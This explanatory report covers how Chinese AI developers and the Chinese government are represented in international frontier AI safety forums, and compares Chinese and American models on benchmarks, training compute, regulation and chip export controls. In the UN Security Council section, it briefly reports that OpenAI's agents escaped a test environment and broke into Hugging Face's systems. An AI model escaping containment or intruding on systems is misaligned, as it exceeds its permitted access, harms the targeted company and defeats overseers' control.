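# Including Chinese developers in international frontier AI safety forums

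## Frontier AI safety forums and where Chinese developers sit in them

Frontier AI safety forums are standing international groups that review the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence systems or coordinate work on it. Some consist of companies, others consist of governments or individual scientists, and a few include all three. Most date from 2023 or later, when governments began to treat large general-purpose models as a possible source of serious harm, either through misuse in cyberattacks and weapons development or through systems acting outside their operators' control.

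The dispute over membership centres on China. The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI systems, and people worldwide use models from both countries. Yet the main body through which American developers exchange safety information had no Chinese members on its mid-2025 list. The Chinese government, meanwhile, attends most of the large intergovernmental meetings on frontier AI safety. People arguing about whether "China" is included often confuse the government's attendance with the developers' membership.

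### Models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. There is no agreed cut-off for "near". It can be based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, or on what the model can do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by a programme with Chinese and British co-leads, uses capability. It sets no threshold for compute or size, and it also includes agents and robots that run on frontier models. A company can count as a frontier developer under one definition but not the other, so any claim about how many frontier developers a forum is missing needs a stated cut-off.

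A developer is the company or laboratory that trains a model, not its government or a national testing institute. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the weights, meaning the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies if it learns of a dangerous flaw after release. The American news agency AP noted in July 2026 that US models are largely closed, while China's open ones appeal particularly to developing countries because they often cost less.

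Eight Chinese developers come up repeatedly in discussions of the frontier:

- DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded, became widely known in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models. Its later V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters.
- Moonshot makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said that the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the largest open-source model in the world.
- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and released GLM-5.2, another open model, in June 2026.
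- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models.
- MiniMax works on models that handle several media as well as text, and on chatbots that play characters.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, develops the Doubao models.
- Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models.
- Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, develops the MiMo models.

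Some of these eight companies have invested in others. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, listed Alibaba and Tencent among the backers of both MiniMax and Zhipu, and Xiaomi among the backers of Zhipu. A forum that admits Zhipu therefore admits a company partly funded by rival developers, which matters for any confidential information shared there.

Two delegations can also agree to cooperate on "safety" but have different work in mind, because the Mandarin term is broader. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University research project, explains that 安全 covers both "safety" and "security" and appears in the compounds for national security and cybersecurity. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, published a framework for AI security in 2018, before the present international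 field of AI safety had taken shape.

### What the forums do

Forums do four kinds of work, and what a new member would gain or give away depends heavily on which kind it is.

In an information exchange, members privately tell one another about weaknesses, incidents and testing methods, some of which may later become public. In a commitment, companies or governments sign a public text, and outsiders can later compare their conduct with it. In joint testing, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results, which requires access to the model and agreement on method. Advisory bodies assess the evidence and publish non-binding conclusions for governments.

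Chinese developers take part in some kinds of forum but not others, partly because forums involve different amounts of disclosure. A developer can sign a public commitment without revealing anything to the other signatories, but it reveals a great deal by sharing how someone broke a model's safeguards. This difference does not explain every case.

### Exchange between companies

The earliest example is Baidu, a Chinese search company that also trains language models. It joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 as its first Chinese member and had left by the middle of 2020. The Partnership, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced in 2016, brings companies together with universities and civil society groups to work out good practice. Baidu's membership shows that an American-led industry body has admitted a Chinese developer before, but it is weak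 evidence about how a frontier forum with Chinese members would fare, because the Partnership dealt more with fairness, labour and transparency than with catastrophic risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, promotes the safe development and deployment of frontier systems. Its members fund its work and take part in its workshops. In June 2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of them American companies. The published criteria cover capability, safety record and willingness to contribute, and do not mention nationality, so no written rule on that page accounts for the absence of Chinese members. The page has no information on whether any Chinese developer has applied.

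### Summits and public commitments

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that 27 countries attended and describes the outcome as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. According to DigiChina, the British hosts invited China despite some fierce opposition, and Beijing sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. Days before the summit, China's foreign ministry had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative. The host listed Alibaba and Tencent among the participating companies.

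The declaration's signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety. Chinese representatives attended the next summit six months later, in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the governments that committed to building a network of AI safety institutes. These institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models or develop ways of testing them.

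At the Seoul summit, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it assesses its models' risks and at what point a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below that point. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. On 7 February 2025, just before the next summit, the British government updated the list. MLex reported four additions: the American firms Nvidia and Magic AI, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI, an open-source language model specialist founded by Kai-Fu Lee. Three of the 20 signatories were then Chinese.

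The commitments are voluntary, and DeepSeek, whose R1 model had sent Nvidia's share price down weeks earlier, was not on the list. On the same day, the OECD launched a tool for developers to report on their safety work under a code of conduct that the G7 had agreed. MLex reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google were taking part.

At the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, China signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined to. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, both the United States and China endorsed a general declaration without binding duties. By then the summits had shifted away from the severe risks discussed at Bletchley in 2023, so China's signature at Paris or New Delhi is weaker evidence of agreement on frontier safety than its signature there.

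### Joint testing

The institutes that governments at the Seoul summit had promised to connect met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint testing exercises, so it works more directly with AI models than any other intergovernmental group.

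China was absent from the founding list, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco sessions. The reason is still unclear. DigiChina recorded several explanations that observers offered in private: bureaucratic friction might have slowed the creation of a Chinese institute, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, and Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina judged that the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason.

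That obstacle shrank in February 2025, when China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the other countries' institutes. But DigiChina expected opposition to Chinese membership to persist, particularly after DeepSeek's releases had increased the sense of competition.

No developer is a member of this network. If China joined, DeepSeek and Moonshot would still be outside it, as OpenAI and Anthropic are.

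### Scientific advice

Advisory bodies generally appoint individuals, which loosens their ties to states and companies. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up an advisory body for one year, whose 39 members included technology executives, government officials and academics. In 2025 the General Assembly created a permanent group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. A Chinese scientist on the panel therefore represents neither the Chinese government nor a Chinese company, and cannot make commitments for either.

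The International Dialogues on AI Safety work in a similar way but have no official mandate. Since October 2023 they have brought together senior scientists from China and Western countries in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Participants issue joint statements, including one from Beijing in 2024 on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The meetings are valuable because they show that leading Chinese and Western researchers can agree on how to describe the danger, but the dialogues cannot require developers to act on that description.

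Chinese companies are most visible in a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-lead its AI Safety and Governance Program. Both held that role for the first report, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposed a governance system centred on the United Nations. The report's contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent.

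A year later, the November 2026 report had a longer list of contributors, with people from all three of those companies and from Baidu, Huawei and Ant Group, a financial technology company with ties to Alibaba. Foreign contributors included the British Standards Institution, the French organisation SaferAI and Dame Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton. Nobody on the list came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance, Xiaomi or any of the large American frontier developers.

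It is unclear how much a name on that list means, because the programme groups its own members with invited experts and people who only sent comments. The writers also say that the conclusions represent no institution's position. The 2026 report leaves out military uses. It favours work that a mixed forum might do, including comparable safety evaluations and joint incident reporting, because fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

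### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

For a few days in September 2026, it looked as though Chinese developers would address the UN Security Council, the most prominent political forum of all. France had convened a Council meeting on AI and international security during the annual General Assembly. The Council had already discussed AI at its first formal meeting on the subject in 2023 (United Nations, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*), at a session chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in 2024, and at an open debate in September 2025 (United Nations, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*). Zhang (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), called the 2026 session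 only the second with AI formally on the agenda, which does not match the UN's summaries.

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek would be among the companies briefing the UN Security Council on AI, according to the version of the report published by The Straits Times, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. One of them said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese firms had been invited to make statements. That source also said that Liang Wenfeng did not plan to attend and warned that arrangements could change at the last minute. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

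No Chinese developer was among the opening speakers announced for the UN Security Council session in New York. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports the speaking order that a French official gave on the eve of the session: Bengio, as a leader of the UN scientific panel, then Sam Altman of OpenAI, then, by remote link, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. A Reuters preview in The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, gave the same names.

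Accounts of the meeting match that list. Reuters' first report, published by Arab News as *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, described executives from three companies briefing the Council. The fuller version, published by The Business Times under the same title, quoted the four briefers and the American and Chinese representatives. Neither version mentions a Chinese company, nor does Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

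DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore probably did not give any of the opening briefings, but the press could have missed a written statement or a short intervention later in the meeting. The session was the Council's 10,228th meeting, according to 红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), a Chinese news report that took the number from the Council's schedule. The Council's verbatim record, S/PV.10228, is the document to check before citing the session as a case of Chinese developers taking part or staying away.

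China spoke through its ambassador, Fu Cong, who called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), which relayed Chinese state television. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed any global regulatory scheme and wanted bodies like the Council to focus on sharing best practice. The two governments disagreed about regulation, but neither position rules out a technical exchange between companies.

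The only Chinese connection on the industry side came from Delangue. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and he told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model in its defence because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Press reports name no speakers from Chinese model developers, however.

Those companies may not have been eager to speak. Reuters reported before the session that the heads of China's leading developers, unlike their American counterparts, had rarely talked in public about AI systems deceiving people or escaping control, and had said little as the debate grew in September. Chinese state media had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic to keep Beijing out of global AI governance. The public evidence does not settle whether the companies were excluded or refused to take part.

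### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has also begun to build its own forum. In July 2026, ahead of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China and 29 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The other founding signatories include Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, according to AP.

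Chinese state media describe the organisation as an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that aims to promote global AI governance. AP reported no role for companies, whether as members, observers or advisers. More than 1,100 companies took part in the conference held the same week, where Huawei displayed its computing systems, but taking part in this trade event did not give them a seat in the organisation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, saw the new body as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement on AI supply chains that includes Japan, Britain, Australia and India; on that view, safety is only part of its purpose.

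The United States and China also have a direct channel. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and by September they had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Press reports describe this channel, too, as one between governments.

### State seats and developer seats

The table gives the date of each membership list or event. Several of these groups have changed since then, or may have.

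| Forum | Function | Date of record | Chinese government present | Chinese developers present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Exchange and good practice | 2018–2020 | No | Baidu, until its departure |
| Bletchley summit | Government declaration | November 2023 | Yes, signed | Alibaba and Tencent attended |
| Seoul summit | Government statements | May 2024 | Yes, but outside the plan for a network of institutes | Zhipu, through the company commitments |
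| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company commitments | February 2025 | No, companies only | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Paris summit | Government declaration | February 2025 | Yes, signed | No company signatories to the declaration |
| New Delhi summit | Government declaration | February 2026 | Yes, endorsed | No company signatories to the declaration |
| Frontier Model Forum | Exchange between companies | June 2025 | No, companies only | None |
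| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Joint testing | Founding list, November 2024 | No | No company seats |
| UN scientific panel | Advice | Created 2025 | No state seats | No company seats |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Advice | Since October 2023 | No state seats | No company seats |
| World Internet Conference safety programme | Advice | November 2026 | State-linked bodies such as CAICT | Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent |
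| UN Security Council session | Political debate | 23 September 2026 | Yes, permanent member | DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly invited; no press account of either speaking |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Intergovernmental cooperation | July 2026 | Yes, founder | No reported role |

China has a seat in most of the intergovernmental forums in the table. The exception is the testing network, which has the most technical work to share of any intergovernmental group. Chinese developers take part in fewer forums, mostly those where participation means signing a public text or contributing to a published report. Since Baidu left the Partnership on AI, no forum in the table has included regular private exchange between a Chinese developer and its American competitors.

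The Chinese developers in these forums are also unrepresentative of the country's frontier companies. Of the eight companies introduced earlier, only MiniMax has both signed the Seoul commitments and contributed to the World Internet Conference reports. Zhipu has signed the commitments, and Alibaba and Tencent have contributed to the reports. DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Xiaomi are in none of these groups, and the closest DeepSeek and Moonshot have come is the reported invitation to New York. A forum could therefore include Chinese companies without having any contact with Moonshot or DeepSeek, the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

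Governments and developers contribute different things to a forum. A government can write rules for every developer in its territory, agree to notify other governments of an incident, and represent the country's position. But it may know little about a particular model before release unless it has required the developer to report. The developer has the test results and the weights and decides when to publish them, subject to its government's demands, but it cannot speak for its competitors. DeepSeek took on no specific duty when China signed the Bletchley Declaration, nor did Moonshot when Zhipu signed at Seoul. A forum that wants early warning of a dangerous capability in a DeepSeek model needs DeepSeek itself to participate, or a Chinese authority that can obtain the information and is willing to pass it on.

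## Counting the frontier releases each bloc governs

The share of frontier releases that a forum misses without Chinese members depends on which models count as frontier models. Estimating it means choosing a cut-off and a period, listing every release that passes, and calculating how many came from developers outside the forum. With 2026 data, the share ranges from none of the releases to all of them. Chinese companies have not set a record for overall capability, but they make the strongest models that anyone can download.

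The number of releases from a bloc differs from the number its laws govern. A model made in Hangzhou may fall under European rules if its developer offers it in Europe, while a model made in California may fall under no Chinese rules.

### Models that set a record

The narrowest cut-off includes only models that were the most capable in the world on release. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks (standardised tests for models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that, from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States.

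The pattern held between February and April 2026, when the record in a later Epoch AI table rose at least four times, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Both companies were on the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 member list, so by this count an all-American forum included the developer of every record-setting model.

That result applies to overall scores, but a Chinese model can still lead on one kind of task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of its coding tests, the highest of any model it measured. A forum concerned mainly with coding would have to count Moonshot among the record-setters.

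Counts of releases omit models that companies keep internal. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### Models within a set distance of the leader

A forum may prefer to count every developer near the top, since a model slightly behind the leader can have much the same dangerous abilities. It must then choose a cut-off, and small changes to it alter the count.

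At the end of May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led the ECI with 159.4 points. The highest-scoring Chinese model in the table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had 151.6. A cut-off of five points below the leader therefore includes no Chinese developers, and a cut-off of eight includes only Moonshot. Widening the cut-off to ten points raises the number to three by adding Alibaba, whose Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, and Zhipu, whose GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. Epoch says that eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are also uncertain, with a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, so a cut-off drawn to the nearest point is less precise than it looks.

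The choice of test matters as much as the distance from the leader. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. A forum that counted developers within five points of the leader would have included the maker of the best open-weight model under the old version but not the new one.

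One explanation for the wider gap is that developers had tuned their models to public test questions. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of version 5, and Epoch has also found evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks. But ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, says version 5 also puts much more weight on practical tasks in which a model works as an agent. Part of the gap may therefore have widened because the index now tests different skills, not because earlier scores were inflated.

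The gap looks much smaller on other tests. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported an estimate by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% in early October. He used LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Three of the top 15 models were Chinese, so a forum without Chinese members would miss a fifth of them. But an October update of the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader.

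Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gave a similarly small figure for March 2026, when Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%. Percentages like these are weak evidence that the two countries are level. On tests where the top models already score above 80 out of 100, a large difference in ability can show up as a few points, and a percentage does not measure how long the follower needs to catch up.

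In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, reaches the opposite conclusion to Lea's. Qian argues that the ECI has consistently shown China well behind in general capability, and that Americans who believe otherwise are often reacting to selected examples. The ECI is better for a general count because it draws on many tests, but a forum that works on one danger, such as cyberattacks, needs a ranking for that danger.

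### The strongest open-weight models

The balance is reversed among models that anyone can download, where Chinese developers lead. The top open-weight entry on the October index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot had not yet published the weights; ITHome reported that it had promised them by 4 November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tied for first place, at 32, among models whose weights were already out. A forum without Chinese members would include none of these three models' developers.

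Those two models were some way below the overall frontier. Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed Anthropic model, scored 36, above every model with released weights. Setting a high capability cut-off before looking for open weights may leave few models to count, or none.

American companies also publish open-weight models, but China's lead in open weights is clearest at the top of the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on the ECI, about 11 points below Kimi K2.6. Competition is closer among models small enough to run on a personal machine. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, had matched Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B at 20 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

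"Chinese" and "open-weight" are also separate categories, though people often treat them as one. Epoch observed at the end of 2025 that nearly all leading Chinese models were open. Alibaba has since offered its largest Qwen 4 model only as a paid service, according to Tom's Hardware. If other Chinese developers do the same, a count of open-weight models will leave out more of China's best models.

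### How far open models trail closed ones

A lag in months is easier to use than a gap in points because it estimates how long a forum has between when a capability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it.

Epoch found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model available trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months. It calculated the lag for each day as the time since the leading closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

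The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly recalculated the index from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

The gap in ECI points, which averaged eight with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11, supports the longer estimate. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an eight-point rise takes about seven months.

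Epoch also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. This study used a different rule from the open-model comparison, counting models within one ECI point as equal, so the two sets of figures do not show that open models are catching up faster than Chinese ones.

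Later in 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an Epoch index of cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Tom's Hardware described the result as a gap in intelligence, but it covers only cyber skills. The same article forecast that the general gap could reach nine months if developers found it harder to distill American models.

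There is also little sign of a Chinese model breaking away from the trend. The American blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The gap appears wider in the newest scores. Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A lag of four to seven months means that members of a forum of American companies will usually encounter a new capability first and can use that time to prepare defences. But they have no say over the Chinese release that later makes a similar capability available to anyone.

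### Notable models and downloads

Broader counts give China a larger share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "notable" AI models, which include influential or widely used systems as well as the most capable ones. The Next Web (2026) reported its figures for 2025 as 50 American models and 30 Chinese, up from 15 Chinese models the year before. Chinese developers made 37.5% of the two countries' combined total. This count measures how much significant work each country produces, and it would overstate what a frontier forum misses without Chinese developers, because a notable model can be well below the frontier.

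Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated in late 2025 that new Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, against just under 16% for American ones. That estimate is now old. Downloads show where open models spread, but they are a poor guide to how much they are used. One company can download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated system may download the same file every day. The figures also exclude closed models such as ChatGPT.

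### Whose rules reach a model

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Act's introductory text lists direct download as one way of doing so. A Chinese developer that publishes weights for European users can therefore have duties under the Act without a European office or a paid European service.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Developers of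 smaller open-weight models are exempt from some documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese developers. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies can sign later, so the current list may differ. Not signing does not exempt a developer from the Act.

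California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish information about the model before release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The definition does not depend on the developer's nationality, but California would need jurisdiction over a foreign company to enforce the law.

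China's rules apply to services and have no compute threshold. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures exempt research and internal use that do not reach the Chinese public. They also cover foreign services offered in mainland China, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not operate there, so the rules mostly do not apply to the models at the top of the ECI.

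### Working out training compute

Whether a model crosses the European or Californian line is often a matter of estimation, because many developers do not publish their training compute. A common approximation needs two numbers:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, for a total of about six.

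Only active parameters count. Many recent models consist of numerous specialised parts, of which only a few work on any given token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the European line and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Epoch's own estimate is the same.

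The calculation also works for GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, the model has 744 billion parameters, activates 40 billion of them at a time and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

GLM-5 is therefore also below both thresholds. Using its total of 744 billion parameters instead of its active parameters would give about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place it above both. For the same reason, Kimi K3's training compute can't be estimated from the 2.8 trillion parameters Moonshot announced without also knowing the active share and the number of training tokens.

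The table sets these results beside other models. Except for GLM-5, the figures are Epoch's estimates.

| Model | Developer's country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | California line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GLM-5 | China | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 (calculated above) | Below | Below |
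| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Above | Below |
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | Above | Above |

Qwen3-Max is the only Chinese model in the table that exceeds the European compute threshold, and Epoch marks the model's compute estimate as speculative. Epoch's table gave no compute figure for several stronger Chinese models from spring 2026, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max Preview. Some of these may also exceed the threshold.

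The formula can also underestimate compute because it leaves out training after the main run. Epoch puts DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, at 4.0 × 10^24, about a fifth more than V3. Qian cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that such training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projected 55% for late 2026. If Zhipu had used half as much compute on this stage as on GLM-5's main run, the model's total would have passed 10^25.

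A compute threshold is also a poor proxy for capability, because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute but scored 148 on the ECI, 22 points higher. The European presumption covers the older GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5. A forum that used 10^25 FLOP as its membership threshold could exclude most of the Chinese developers with well-known models. A threshold of 10^26 might exclude all of them, and by Epoch's estimate even GPT-5 would fall below it.

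### Jurisdiction after the weights are public

Regulators have the most control over a model that stays on its developer's servers. If they order a change, the developer can add a safeguard, cut off a user or withdraw the service, and the change reaches everyone at once.

Open weights spread that control across many companies and countries. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model on an American website, a German company downloads and modifies it, and customers in Brazil use the result. Chinese authorities can give DeepSeek orders, and the EU can enforce duties on DeepSeek as the original provider and on the German company for its own product. American authorities may be able to make the website remove the file. Brazil can regulate the service its residents use. Even together, the four could not change or delete every copy, so someone with the model on a private computer could keep running it and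 remove its safeguards.

Licence terms do not solve the problem. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models exclude users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Such terms may limit a developer's legal exposure, but people in those places can still obtain a copy, and the developer may never learn of it.

The main opportunity to prevent harm therefore comes before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. The Chinese authorities have the most direct power over a Chinese company at that stage, though their existing rules apply to public services in China, not to every upload of weights. The EU can set conditions for entering its market, but its strictest duties may not apply to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

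## How chip export controls change that count

The number of frontier releases from China depends partly on how many advanced chips its developers can use. The United States has limited that supply since October 2022 through export controls, which require government permission before listed goods go to certain countries or companies.

Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy or rent, and so how much computing capacity they have. With less capacity, a developer can train fewer large models and serve fewer paying customers. It may then release fewer frontier models, or publish the weights of models it lacks the capacity to run for everyone. The evidence is much better for the effect on chips than for the effect on releases.

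### From the 2022 rule to the H200

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to those versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

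Later rules dealt with manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) covered more goods made abroad with American technology, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for contract chipmakers that handle advanced chips.

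Policy on finished chips then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant licences. IFP, a Washington think tank, later noted that the government had approved only limited quantities. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip from 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January.

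The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it still mattered for frontier work. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

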